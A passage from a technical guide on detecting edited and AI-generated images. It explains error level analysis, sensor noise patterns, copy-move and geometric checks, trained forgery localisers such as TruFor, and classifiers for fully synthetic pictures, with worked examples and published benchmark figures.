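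White in an ELA picture therefore doesn't mean "edited". FotoForensics' *Tutorial*, from a website that offers ELA, recommends comparing edges with similar edges and surfaces with similar surfaces. Even then, a difference can have an innocent explanation. Saving a picture in Photoshop can automatically sharpen its edges, which makes them brighter under ELA. FotoForensics also warns that a screenshot mostly contains traces of the screenshot software.

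ELA also misses edits. A fake photograph that circulated after the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed a tourist on the roof of the World Trade Center with an airliner approaching from behind. When Krawetz ran ELA on it, the date stamp and the stripe on the plane's nose stood out, but the plane itself did not, because the picture had been resaved too many times since the plane was added. ELA also showed nothing unusual in a picture of President George W. Bush's 2006 visit to the National Security Agency, although someone had inserted Admiral Ackbar, an alien from *Star Wars*.

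The evidence for ELA consists mostly of single pictures like these, which can't show how often it is wrong. ELA also has no fixed rule for how bright an area must be to count as suspicious, so two people may read the same result differently. A checker can reasonably use ELA to choose an area for closer testing, but not to reach a verdict.

A related test, the *JPEG ghost*, resaves the picture at many quality settings instead of one. If a pasted area was once a JPEG of quality 60, it changes least when resaved at 60 and shows up as a dark patch. According to Bianchi and Piva, this works only if the pasted area had a lower quality than the rest of the picture.

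### The sensor's noise pattern

Tiny manufacturing flaws make some sensor pixels slightly more sensitive to light than others. The resulting pattern, called *photo-response non-uniformity* or PRNU, stays the same from one photograph to the next and differs between sensors. The usual model is

I = I₀(1 + K) + noise

where I is the recorded brightness of a pixel, I₀ is the brightness a perfect sensor would record, and K is that pixel's fixed error. If K is 0.01 and the true brightness is 100, the pixel records 101 on average. The last term covers all random disturbances.

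The test has four steps:

1. Collect reference photographs from the same camera. *A novel framework for image forgery localization* (2013) calls for at least a few dozen.
2. Remove the noise from each one with a filter, giving a smooth version D, and subtract D from the original to get the residual R. Estimate K for each pixel as the sum of R × D over all the references, divided by the sum of D². The random noise largely cancels out, and the fixed pattern remains.
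3. Calculate the residual of the suspicious picture in the same way.
4. Slide a window across the picture and calculate the correlation between its residual and the expected pattern, which is brightness times K. A low correlation means the camera's pattern is missing there.

A rough calculation shows why the window must be large. Suppose K is typically about 1%, the brightness is 100 and the random noise is about 5 levels. The pattern then contributes about 1 level, so even with a perfect estimate of K the correlation in an untouched area is only about 1/√(1² + 5²), or 0.20. In an area without the pattern, the correlation varies around zero by about 1/√N, where N is the number of pixels in the window. That is 0.016 for a window of 64 × 64 pixels, so 0.20 stands out. For a window of 8 × 8 it is 0.125, and 0.20 could easily arise by chance. The test can therefore find a pasted person, but probably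 not a changed digit on a distant sign.

The pattern can also be weak in unedited areas. It is proportional to brightness, so it fades in dark areas. In heavily textured areas, the filter leaves behind some of the picture's content, which swamps the signal, as Verdoliva notes. High ISO settings, which photographers use in poor light, may add noise and lower the correlation further, according to *On Addressing the Impact of ISO Speed upon PRNU and Forgery Detection* (2020). Many versions of the test therefore predict how strong the correlation should be in each area, given its content.

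Automatic processing in modern phones leaves patterns that many phones of the same model share, which can make a picture seem to match the wrong phone. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found such patterns in several Galaxy models. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, tested the effect on 1,200 photographs from 30 recent phones. With the threshold set so that 5% of comparisons with the wrong phone were accepted as matches, the standard score recognised only 11.2% of true matches for iPhone 17 Pro Max phones running iOS 26.1.

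Most of that loss was reversible. When Loison and colleagues subtracted the average score for other phones of the same model and software version, the figure rose to 93.8%, so each phone's individual pattern was still detectable despite the shared one. But this group had only four phones, and the correction assumes that the true phone is among the candidates. The experiment also matched entire photographs to phones, whereas finding an edit relies on far fewer pixels at a time.

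The sensor test is practical when the photographer cooperates or a newsroom has other pictures from the same camera. Reference photographs are usually unavailable for an anonymous viral picture.

### Colour-filter and resampling traces

The colour-filter test needs no reference photographs. Software might estimate a missing green value as 105 if the recorded values on either side are 100 and 110. Estimated values tend to lie between their neighbours, so recorded values are more often the highest or lowest in their surroundings. A program can work out the position of the filter mosaic in each part of the picture by checking where these extremes occur.

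The mosaic usually repeats every 2 × 2 pixels, which allows four positions, so an area pasted at random has a 3 in 4 chance of being misaligned with the rest of the picture. The best test scored 0.68 on such shifts, but only 0.13 on a set of pictures with a mixture of traces, where many of the pictures were also JPEG-compressed. JPEG discards the fine detail that contains the trace, and shrinking a picture destroys it too. The test is therefore best suited to large, lightly compressed originals.

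*Resampling* leaves a similar trace, this time from the forger's software. To make a pasted face fit, a forger often has to enlarge or rotate it, and the editing program calculates new pixels from the old ones. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 10, 20, 40 and 30, inserting the average between each pair gives 10, **15**, 20, **30**, 40, **35**, 30. Each inserted value, in bold, can be predicted exactly from its neighbours. Popescu and Farid (2004), in *Statistical tools for digital forensics*, were among the first to design tests for correlations that tampering creates.

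A resampling test predicts each pixel from its neighbors and looks for an area where the prediction is unusually good at regular intervals. It finds nothing if the forger pasted the object at its original size and angle. If someone later resized the whole picture, the pattern appears everywhere. JPEG's block grid also repeats at regular intervals and can be mistaken for resampling.

### Areas copied within one picture

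An area copied from elsewhere in the same picture comes from the same camera as its surroundings and often has the same noise and JPEG quality, so many of the tests above are poorly suited to detecting it. But a program can search the picture for the two matching areas.

The faster approach uses *keypoints*, which are distinctive spots such as corners. Software describes the area around each keypoint with a list of numbers that changes little if someone rotates or resizes the area. It then pairs keypoints with similar lists and keeps groups of pairs that fit the same movement. For example, if keypoints at (100, 200), (130, 220) and (115, 250) match others at (400, 180), (430, 200) and (415, 230), all three pairs have the same shift of (300, −20) pixels, whereas accidental matches would point in different directions.

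Smooth areas such as sky or bare wall have few keypoints. A slower approach divides the picture into small overlapping blocks and compares the blocks instead. *An Evaluation of Popular Copy-Move Forgery Detection Approaches* (2012) tested both approaches on forgeries made from 48 pictures and 87 copied pieces. Keypoints gave good results with little computing, but blocks worked better in low-contrast areas and where the content repeats.

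Repeated content is also the main source of false alarms, because real windows and railings do look alike. *Image Copy-Move Forgery Detection and Localization Scheme* (2024) found that the block methods it tested almost always produced several small false marks on such pictures, while the keypoint methods marked large false areas whenever they went wrong. A checker should therefore look for matches that construction or manufacturing couldn't explain, such as two people with identical creases in their clothes.

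Copy-move detection normally finds two matching areas without showing which is the copy, as *Discriminating Original Region from Duplicated One in Copy-Move Forgery* (2019) points out. The JPEG grid can help. When part of a JPEG is moved to a random position, its grid falls out of line with the rest of the picture in 63 cases out of 64, so if only one of the two areas is misaligned, it is probably the copy.

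### Perspective, shadows and reflections

Resaving, shrinking or cropping a picture leaves straight lines straight, so geometric tests can work on a screenshot that is useless for compression and noise tests. However, geometric tests need suitable objects in the scene and a person who marks them carefully.

Parallel lines that recede from the camera, such as the rails of a railway, appear to meet at a *vanishing point*. In a simple camera model, a point at position (X, Y, Z) appears in the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length. As a line with direction (a, b, c) recedes, its image approaches the point (fa/c, fb/c). *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* (2023) explains that this limiting point depends only on the line's direction, so all lines parallel to it share the same vanishing point.

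Any two lines on a flat picture cross unless they are parallel, so two lines crossing proves nothing. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) therefore uses three or more lines. A checker could extend three window ledges on a wall until they meet, then see whether the top edge of a suspicious sign on that wall, when extended, passes through the same point.

Retouching can also bend lines that should be straight. In a magazine photograph of a celebrity chef, Krawetz noticed that the edge of a wall bent near her shoulder and that the grid on the wallpaper became wavy between her arm and hip, and concluded that someone had probably used a warping tool to make her look thinner. A lens can also bend lines, but it would not distort only the small area beside a person's waist.

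Shadows give a similar test. Light travels in a straight line from the source, past the top of an object, to the tip of the object's shadow. In the picture, a line from the shadow's tip through the object's top must therefore lead to the place where the light source is or would be. Suppose a street scene is 800 pixels high, the sun is in front of the camera just above the frame, and the checker measures positions from the lower left corner:

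| Object | Top of object | Tip of shadow | Height of the line at x = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence post | (200, 450) | (100, 300) | 900 |
| Woman | (400, 500) | (350, 300) | 900 |
| Bollard | (600, 420) | (625, 300) | 900 |
| Man | (700, 500) | (750, 300) | 1,300 |

For the fence post, the line rises 150 pixels over a horizontal distance of 100, a slope of 1.5. The top of the post is 300 pixels horizontally from x = 500, so the line reaches a height of 450 + 1.5 × 300 = 900 there. The lines for the woman and the bollard pass through the same point, (500, 900), but the man's line misses it by about 97 pixels. To fit the others, the tip of his shadow would have to be at (800, 300), 50 pixels further right. If the checker can place the tip to within 10 pixels, a marking error doesn't explain the difference, and the man or his shadow was probably added or moved.

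This reasoning assumes that one light source cast all four shadows, that the checker has matched each shadow tip to the right part of the object, and that the lens hasn't noticeably bent the lines. Street lamps at night violate the first assumption, and a cloudy sky leaves no sharp shadow tips to mark. The ground doesn't have to be flat. When the sun is behind the photographer, the lines meet on the shadow side, below the horizon. Comparing the directions of shadows on the ground alone is unreliable, because perspective makes parallel shadows spread apart in genuine photographs.

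Lines that join points on objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are parallel in the scene, so they should share a vanishing point in the image. A viewer can also spot some forgeries without measuring because, as Krawetz notes, forgers may remove an object but leave its reflection, or add an object without one.

The shading on people's faces can reveal the direction of the light even when there are no clear shadows. Krawetz mapped how brightness changed from pixel to pixel in the Admiral Ackbar picture. The real people all had similar shading along their left edges, but the alien's left edge was darker, which suggested a different light source. This exposed a forgery that ELA had missed, although it is hard to judge light precisely on the alien's spotted skin.

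### Use against generative edits

The compression and sensor tests can still find a spliced edit, because the pixels around the new content keep their original history. The conditions above still apply, including a suitable pair of JPEG qualities and no resizing in between. A fully regenerated edit removes the contrast these tests need, which is consistent with the near-total failure of the compression-based localiser CAT-Net on such edits. If reference photographs are available, the sensor test should find the camera's pattern missing across the whole frame. That would show the file is not a direct copy from the camera, but it would not show what changed in it.

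Copy-move matching has become much less useful for detecting removed objects. A forger who covers a person with pavement copied from nearby leaves a duplicate, but a generative model generates new pavement that matches nothing else in the picture.

Geometric checks don't depend on original pixels, so they can expose both kinds of generative edit. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) trained classifiers that saw only geometric features such as shadows and perspective lines. These classifiers reliably identified generated images that had been chosen because they fooled simpler pixel-based classifiers. That result is about image models from 2023, and *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* was already training models to respect perspective that year. Shadows remain one of 12 checks in *ClueAegis* (2026), an automated detector for generated images. A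 clear violation is still good evidence of an edit, but correct shadows and perspective are weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Many edits, such as changing the words on a placard, also leave shadows and edges unchanged.

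## Trained networks that map altered areas

Each test described so far looks for one kind of trace, so a checker has to guess which test suits the file. A trained forgery localiser is a neural network that can check for several kinds at once.

### How a localiser learns

Each training example pairs a forged picture with a mask that marks altered pixels as 1 and all others as 0. Drawing masks by hand is slow, so researchers make most of their examples automatically. A program cuts an object out of one photograph, pastes it into another and records where it went.

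Most localisers analyse a filtered copy of the picture as well as its colours. The filter predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error. If three pixels in a row have brightness 102, 105 and 106, the outer two average 104, so the filter keeps a difference of 1. A smooth sky almost disappears, while noise, fine texture and sharp edges remain. *SRM filters*, which come from research on finding hidden messages in pictures, use fixed formulas of this kind, while a *Bayar convolution* adjusts its formula during training.

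The network then outputs a value *a* between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The penalty is −log *a* for an altered pixel and −log(1 − *a*) for a genuine one, so confident mistakes are penalised most. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to lower the total penalty. Altered pixels are usually a small minority, so a network could keep its penalty low by marking almost no pixels as altered. Two widely used localisers, CAT-Net and TruFor, therefore use a training penalty that counts errors on altered pixels five times as much as errors on genuine ones.

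This weighting pushes the values above the actual chance of alteration. If a share *p* of the training pixels with a certain appearance are altered, their average penalty is −5*p* log *a* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *a*), which is lowest at *a* = 5*p*/(1 + 4*p*). That is 0.5 when *p* is one-sixth and 0.9 when *p* is about 0.64. At the usual threshold of 0.5, even a perfectly trained network would therefore mark pixels with only a one-in-six chance of being altered. The formula is only approximate for TruFor, because its training adds a second penalty.

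ManTra-Net (2019) combined SRM filters with a Bayar convolution. It learned to recognise many kinds of manipulation and then looked for pixels that differed from their surroundings. According to *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*, the network was unreliable on recompressed images because JPEG compression was one of the manipulations it learned to recognise. MVSS-Net (2021) added a branch to detect the boundaries of pasted areas. Its training also penalised errors in classifying whole images as authentic or manipulated.

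### CAT-Net: compression coefficients and pixels

CAT-Net has one branch for colour pixels and another for the JPEG coefficients stored in the file. An ordinary image network can't make much use of raw coefficients because it applies the same calculation at every position, while each position in an 8 × 8 block stands for a different pattern.

CAT-Net solves this by spreading the coefficients over 21 layers, numbered 0 to 20. A coefficient of 3 or −3 puts a 1 in layer 3 and a 0 in the others, and anything beyond 20 in either direction goes into the last layer. Averaging each layer over an area gives the histogram in which double compression leaves gaps, but the layers also preserve the position of every coefficient. The next calculations move eight pixels at a time, so they compare coefficients for the same pattern in neighbouring blocks. The network also reads the quantization step sizes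 from the file.

Before training on forgeries, the coefficient branch was trained to distinguish JPEGs saved once from JPEGs saved twice, using about a million pictures with 1,120 different tables of step sizes. It classified 93.9% of held-out pictures correctly. Standard networks given pixels or raw coefficients classified every picture as saved once, which was correct 54.1% of the time.

The practice helped greatly when images had compression traces. On GRIP, a set with 80 copy-move forgeries, it raised F1 from 0.25 to 0.76. This version of F1 uses the better score of the map and its inverse, so it measures how well the network separates two areas, not whether it identifies which one is altered. On CoMoFoD, whose source photographs had never been compressed, the full network scored only 0.14.

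For the main training, the developers combined three public collections with 800,000 automatically generated forgeries and 24,462 genuine photographs. They drew equally from each collection in every round so that the largest would not dominate.

### TruFor: a noise fingerprint and a map of its own reliability

In *TruFor*, Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) trained their network in three phases. In the first, it learned to extract a "fingerprint" called Noiseprint++ by training only on genuine photographs, 24,757 in total, from 1,475 camera models. Software cut out 64 × 64 pixel patches and gave each patch one of 512 editing histories, such as resizing followed by compression. Two patches should have the same fingerprint only if they share a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history.

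For each patch *i*, the penalty is

−log( Σ e^(−*s*) over matching patches / Σ e^(−*s*) over all other patches ),

where *s* is the squared distance between the fingerprint of *i* and that of the other patch. With one matching patch at *s* = 1 and three non-matching ones at *s* = 4, the penalty is 0.14. If all four are at *s* = 1, it rises to 1.39. Training therefore pulls matching fingerprints together and pushes the others apart. Unlike the sensor test in the previous section, this needs no reference photographs from the camera, because the network only checks whether the fingerprint is consistent across the picture.

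In the second phase, the network learned to combine the fingerprint with the colour image and produce a heat map, using the same forgeries as CAT-Net. In the third, it learned to predict where that heat map is reliable. The target for each pixel is

*t* = (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*) + *ga*,

where *g* is the true mask and *a* is the heat map value. A value of 0.9 gives *t* = 0.9 on an altered pixel but only 0.1 on a genuine one. After training, the network estimates *t* without the mask and displays it as a *confidence map*.

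The confidence map also improves the score for the whole image. Suppose a genuine picture has four equal areas with heat map values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The plain average is 0.30. If the confidence values are 0.1 for the first area and 0.9 for the rest, the confidence-weighted average is only 0.13. TruFor calculates four such statistics from the heat map and four from the confidence map, and a small classifier turns these eight numbers into a score.

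Guillaro and colleagues measured the effect at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over seven test sets:

| Source of the whole-image score | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged | Forgeries caught |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net, highest heat map value | 58.4% | 88.2% |
| MVSS-Net | 71.5% | 88.6% |
| TruFor, highest heat map value | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| TruFor, without the confidence map | 14.1% | 57.5% |
| TruFor, complete | 9.1% | 65.6% |

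Taking the highest value produces many false alarms at this threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.955 cut CAT-Net's false alarms to 16.0% of genuine pictures, but the network then detected only 61.8% of forgeries. The complete TruFor has by far the lowest false-alarm rate at the standard threshold, but it misses about a third of forgeries.

### MMFusion: several filters in one network

*MMFusion* (Triaridis, Tsigos and Mezaris, 2023) builds on TruFor's design, using SRM filters and a Bayar convolution alongside the fingerprint. Small blocks process the three filtered images separately, and another block mixes them before they join the colour image. The final stage multiplies parts of the internal signal by learned weights to bring out faint differences. These changes increase the network's size only from 68.7 to 68.9 million parameters.

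Triaridis and colleagues compared the filters by training the basic design with one filter at a time. On DSO-1, a set of pictures with people pasted in from other photographs, F1 was 0.90 with the fingerprint alone and 0.79 with SRM alone. On COVERAGE, which contains only copy-move forgeries, F1 was 0.58 with the fingerprint and 0.63 with SRM. Like other camera traces, the fingerprint helps little with areas copied within one picture, but pasting may still leave unusual edges, which SRM detects.

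They also blanked out one filter at a time in the finished network. Removing SRM lowered F1 by 0.24 on COVERAGE, and removing the fingerprint lowered it by 0.20 on DSO-1. Removing the Bayar convolution made almost no difference on average.

### Results on the standard test sets

Researchers usually compare localisers on a few older collections. The table shows F1 scores at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The MMFusion scores come from Triaridis and colleagues, and the rest come from Guillaro and colleagues.

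| Test set | Genuine / forged | Forgeries | ManTra-Net | MVSS-Net | CAT-Net | TruFor | MMFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA v1+ | 800 / 921 | Splicing, copy-move | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Columbia | 183 / 180 | Splicing | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| COVERAGE | 100 / 100 | Copy-move | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| NIST16 | 160 / 160 | Splicing, copy-move | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Not tested |
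| DSO-1 | 100 / 100 | Splicing of people | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

TruFor and MMFusion are clearly better than the older networks, but neither is best on every dataset. Small differences between them mean little, partly because MMFusion's F1 uses either the map or its inverse, whichever scores higher. NIST16 is hard for every network tested on it. Whole-image scores vary just as much across datasets, with TruFor's AUC ranging from 0.996 on Columbia to 0.76 on NIST16.

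Most of these sets are also too small to measure false alarms precisely. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 100 genuine photographs, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%.

Published F1 figures for the same network can be higher than these because some researchers use the true mask to choose the best threshold for each picture. This raises TruFor's average over eight sets from 0.70 to 0.79 and ManTra-Net's from 0.36 to 0.49.

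### Why familiar test pictures inflate scores

The same people often made many of the forged pictures in a collection, using the same software and file settings. A network can learn to recognize traces of their methods and settings instead of signs of forgery, and this will raise its score when it is tested on the same collection.

*Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* gives file counts that show how easily this could happen. In CASIA v2, a common training set, 7,437 of the 7,491 genuine pictures are JPEGs, but only 2,057 of the 5,105 forgeries are. A detector that labelled every non-JPEG file fake would catch 60% of these forgeries and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the genuine pictures, without examining any pixels. In the Fantastic Reality collection, all 19,423 forgeries use the same table of JPEG step sizes, while the genuine pictures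 use 153 different tables.

CAT-Net, TruFor and MMFusion all trained on CASIA v2, which makes CASIA v1 the least independent test in the table. The two versions originally shared genuine photographs, so researchers replaced those in v1 with pictures from another collection and called the result CASIA v1+. This removed the duplicates, but the forgeries still resemble those in the training set. MVSS-Net, also trained on CASIA v2, had an AUC of 0.93 on CASIA v1+ but only 0.58 on NIST16 and 0.55 on DSO-1. It did well on Columbia too, but so did several other networks.

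Du and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with forged documents by changing the training pictures and keeping the test pictures the same. When they trained CAT-Net separately on each of four document collections and tested it on pictures from the same collection, its F1 averaged 0.58. When they trained it on a fifth collection instead, its F1 on the same test pictures averaged 0.30.

### Comparisons under common conditions

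Developers train their networks on different pictures, so a higher score may come from better training data rather than a better design. Du and colleagues addressed this by training 22 networks on the same mixture of face swaps, traditional forgeries, generated images and altered documents, then testing them on 11 sets of pictures. Five of those sets came from collections that had also supplied training pictures.

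The specialised localisers did worse than two general-purpose image networks. TruFor and MVSS-Net both averaged an AUC of 0.74, while Swin and ConvNeXt, which have no forensic parts, both reached 0.82. On Columbia, TruFor's AUC fell to 0.31, so it usually ranked genuine pictures as more suspicious than forged ones. In a further experiment, adding noise, edge or frequency filters to general-purpose networks mostly made them worse.

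These results don't overturn TruFor's own tests, because Du and colleagues shrank most pictures to 256 × 256 pixels, which destroys much of the noise and compression evidence that the filters detect. They also trained on whole-image labels without masks, so the localisers had no examples of where the edits were. Shrinking doesn't fully explain the results, however, since a newer detector called Effort had an AUC of 0.98 on Columbia. A localiser needs the picture at its original size, so a website that shrinks uploads before analysing them may give much worse results than the published ones.

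### Language models that use forensic tools

A heat map shows where a network detected something unusual but not what it detected. Some researchers therefore use multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text and can write an explanation. These models recognise objects and scenes well but largely miss faint noise and compression traces.

In *ForgeryVCR*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave such a model four tools: error level analysis, the Noiseprint++ fingerprint, a frequency plot and a zoom. The model examines the picture, chooses a tool, receives its output as a new picture and decides whether to continue. It ends by giving a verdict and drawing a box around any altered area, and a separate program turns the box into a mask. Training rewarded correct verdicts, accurate boxes and tool use that led to a correct result.

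The system correctly classified 82.4% of 25,588 test pictures from nine sets, compared with 74.9% for a version of TruFor retrained on the same training data. This comparison puts localisers at a disadvantage because it counted a picture as forged if even one pixel in the heat map passed 0.5. The retrained TruFor also had much less training data than the original version. TruFor still drew better masks on DSO-1, with an IoU of 0.79 against the system's 0.51.

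Wang and colleagues found that the model was less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. Its accuracy on eight of the sets fell from 82.6% to 77.1% when it used tools, and from 75.6% to 72.2% when it didn't. The most accurate version therefore shows a checker its tool outputs but no written reasoning.

They then used another language model to check whether each piece of written reasoning described the picture and the tool outputs correctly and made logical sense. The model flagged 9,881 of the 25,588 pieces, or 39%, as hallucinated, meaning they included unsupported statements. This is a weak test of truth because no people checked the model's judgements, and the model belongs to the same family as the system it was judging.

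Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *ManipShield*, put more emphasis on explanation. Their model produces a verdict, boxes and a list of cues such as odd lighting or blurred texture, then writes a paragraph from these results. To make reference texts, human annotators compared original and edited pictures, drew boxes and recorded cues. ChatGPT turned their notes into prose, which people then revised.

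The references are therefore quite well grounded, but the test measured only how similar the model's explanations were to them. Software converted each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and calculated how closely the two vectors aligned. The average similarity was 0.815, compared with 0.721 for ChatGPT-4o. An explanation that puts a false shadow on the left of a face could score almost as high as one that correctly puts it on the right. Xu and colleagues did not report whether individual statements were true, so the score is evidence only that the explanations resemble good ones. Their reported accuracy of 93.7% on CASIA v2 also calls for caution, because the model was trained on four-fifths of that collection and tested on the rest.

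A checker can still use a written explanation as a list of places to look. If the explanation mentions a missing reflection, anyone can check whether the reflection is missing. A statement about "inconsistent noise" is much harder to verify and shouldn't count as evidence separate from the verdict.

### Reading a heat map

Guillaro and colleagues recommend looking at the whole-image score first and using the heat map only if the score indicates a forgery. On a genuine photograph, the map shows random statistical oddities that people can easily read meaning into. Checking the score first reduces false alarms, but any forgery the score fails to flag will be missed.

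The most convincing mark is a compact area whose outline follows something a forger could have added or replaced, such as a person or a sign. Scattered specks are much weaker evidence, as are marks on overexposed lamps, black clothing or blank walls, where there is little normal noise to compare. If the tool provides a confidence map, a mark with low confidence is probably a false alarm, but a thin band of low confidence around a compact mark is normal because pixels at the boundary are hard to classify. The confidence map can also be wrong. In two of TruFor's published failures, it gave low confidence to correctly marked forgeries because the areas were very uniform.

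Trained networks can wrongly mark faces and other prominent objects as altered. Guillaro and colleagues found that other localisers often marked the most noticeable or strongly coloured parts of genuine pictures. Triaridis and colleagues found that their single-filter networks marked too much around people and faces, and in one case marked an unaltered golfer. The training pictures probably contribute, because automatic forgeries often consist of whole objects pasted into a scene, so a network learns to mark objects more readily than backgrounds. A checker can test for this bias by running the same tool on a few genuine photographs of similar scenes, preferably from the same source. If the tool marks faces in those too, a marked face in the suspicious picture is weak evidence of forgery.

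Like the JPEG tests, the map can mark the wrong side of a boundary, for example if the pasted part fills most of the frame. A second tool can help only if it relies on different traces. TruFor and MMFusion share a fingerprint and much of their training data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between TruFor and a JPEG test.

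## Detecting images generated entirely by AI

A heat map is of little help with a picture made entirely by a generative model, because every part of the picture has the same origin. A synthetic image detector instead gives the whole picture one score, based on traces that generators tend to leave throughout it.

### Traces left by generators

Most image generators work on a compact version of the picture and enlarge it in stages. The simplest method turns each value into a 2 × 2 block of identical values. The network then adjusts the values with the same calculation at every position, so the four pixels end up different but still related in a regular way. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* that both GANs and diffusion models commonly use this *upsampling*.

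Upsampling also affects an image's *spectrum*, which describes the image as a mixture of waves, from broad changes in brightness to differences between adjacent pixels. A pattern that repeats every few pixels produces a peak at one frequency. From about 2020, researchers built detectors that looked for such peaks, but according to *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a small change to a GAN's upsampling layer was enough to remove the peaks. More recent work looks for subtler signs. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that generated images have a pronounced rise at the highest frequencies. In *Generalizable AI-generated Image Detection Based on Fractal Self-similarity in the Spectrum*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that different parts of a generated image's spectrum share the same structure, which they attribute to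 building a detailed picture from a compact one.

Many diffusion models first generate a compact code, which a separate network, the *decoder*, turns into pixels. The decoder leaves its own fingerprint on every picture the model produces. Pictures from the same decoder can still differ in how easy they are to detect. In *REALIS*, a test collection covering 42 generators, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) found images from Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo harder to detect than those from FLUX.1-dev, although all three use the same decoder.

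A generated picture also lacks the noise and colour-filter traces of a real camera. Their absence is weak evidence on its own, because shrinking and recompression remove the same traces from genuine photographs. Generators can also imitate some of them. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) notes that a diffusion model trained on JPEGs produces images with JPEG-like patterns.

### Classifiers trained on artefacts

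The most direct approach is to train a neural network on many genuine and generated pictures to tell them apart. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did this in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, using 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from a single GAN, ProGAN. Their detector is usually called CNNDetect. During training, they gave each image a 50% chance of blurring and a 50% chance of JPEG compression, so that the network would not rely on traces that disappear easily.

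They then tested the detector on 11 generators, using average precision, a ranking score on which guessing gets 50% when half the pictures are fake. Blurring and compressing the training pictures raised the score on another GAN, BigGAN, from 72.2% to 88.2%, although the test pictures were not blurred or compressed. The same processing lowered the score from 93.6% to 63.9% on a tool that sharpens small pictures, probably because the tool's traces are in the fine detail that blurring removes.

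CNNDetect worked well on GANs but failed on the generators that replaced them. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* that it recognised over 99% of genuine photographs but caught only 3% of images from a latent diffusion model and 5% from each of two other new generators. Its average accuracy was about 52%, close to chance, because it labelled almost every image real. It had learned to look for GAN patterns and to treat any picture without them as a photograph.

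NPR, the detector that Tan and colleagues built, looks for upsampling directly:

1. It divides the picture into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels.
2. It subtracts the first pixel in each block from all four. Brightness values of 118, 120, 119 and 123 become 0, 2, 1 and 5.
3. A small neural network classifies the picture from these differences.

Tan and colleagues trained NPR on four categories of ProGAN images and tested it on 28 generators, where it beat earlier methods by 11.6%. NPR still reached 96.8% accuracy on an older test collection in *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit that reran many detectors, compared with 53.2% for CNNDetect. On newer generators, including GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana, it averaged only 61.9% in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), with results on individual sets from about 50% to 97%.

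### Features from pretrained vision models

Ojha and colleagues thought that CNNDetect failed because its training let it become too specialised. Their detector, UnivFD, uses CLIP, a network already trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP turns a picture into 768 numbers describing its content and appearance. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on those numbers.

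One version stores the numbers for many known photographs and ProGAN images, then finds the closest match to the new picture. If the nearest fake is at a distance of 0.12 and the nearest photograph at 0.20, it labels the picture fake. The other version multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

On generators outside the GAN family, the weighted version was correct about 82% of the time, compared with 53% to 58% for variants of CNNDetect. This advantage came largely from not retraining CLIP, since accuracy on latent diffusion images fell to about 51% when Ojha and colleagues retrained the whole network on the same pictures.

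*Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection* (2024) describes RINE, which takes a summary from each of the successive blocks in which CLIP processes a picture and joins these summaries together. UnivFD reads only the last block's output, which mainly describes what the picture shows. The summaries from earlier blocks preserve more of the fine texture in which generators leave traces.

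### Reconstruction and spectral tests

A diffusion model should find it easier to reproduce a picture of the kind it can generate than a photograph. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*:

1. A diffusion model converts the picture into noise in a series of steps, by default 20.
2. The model runs the steps in reverse and rebuilds the picture.
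3. Software calculates |*x* − *x*′| at every pixel, where *x* is the original value and *x*′ is the rebuilt one.
4. A classifier trained on such difference maps gives the verdict.

For example, a pixel with a value of 120 might be reconstructed as 121 in a generated image but as 131 in a photograph, giving differences of 1 and 11. DIRE performed almost perfectly on its developers' own image collection, but Grommelt and colleagues note that its performance fell drastically on GenImage, a larger collection.

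*AEROBLADE* (2024) describes a simpler test for latent diffusion images. The test converts the picture into a compact code and back without running the diffusion steps, then measures how much the picture changed. It needs no training on fakes, but it works best when the checker has the decoder that made the picture, and companies that keep their image models private don't release their decoders. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists dependence on the chosen model and the computing time they can require as main weaknesses of reconstruction tests.

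SPAI learns the spectrum of genuine photographs instead of the traces of particular generators. Its network trains by restoring frequencies that have been removed from photographs, and so learns how fine and coarse detail normally fit together. *FiSeR* (2026) explains that SPAI compares the picture being checked with two filtered versions, one containing only low frequencies and the other only high ones. An unusual relationship between the three suggests a generated image. SPAI works on patches and combines the results, so it can analyse a picture of any size without shrinking it. In its developers' tests on 13 generators, it improved on the previous best AUC by 5.5%.

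### Shortcut learning

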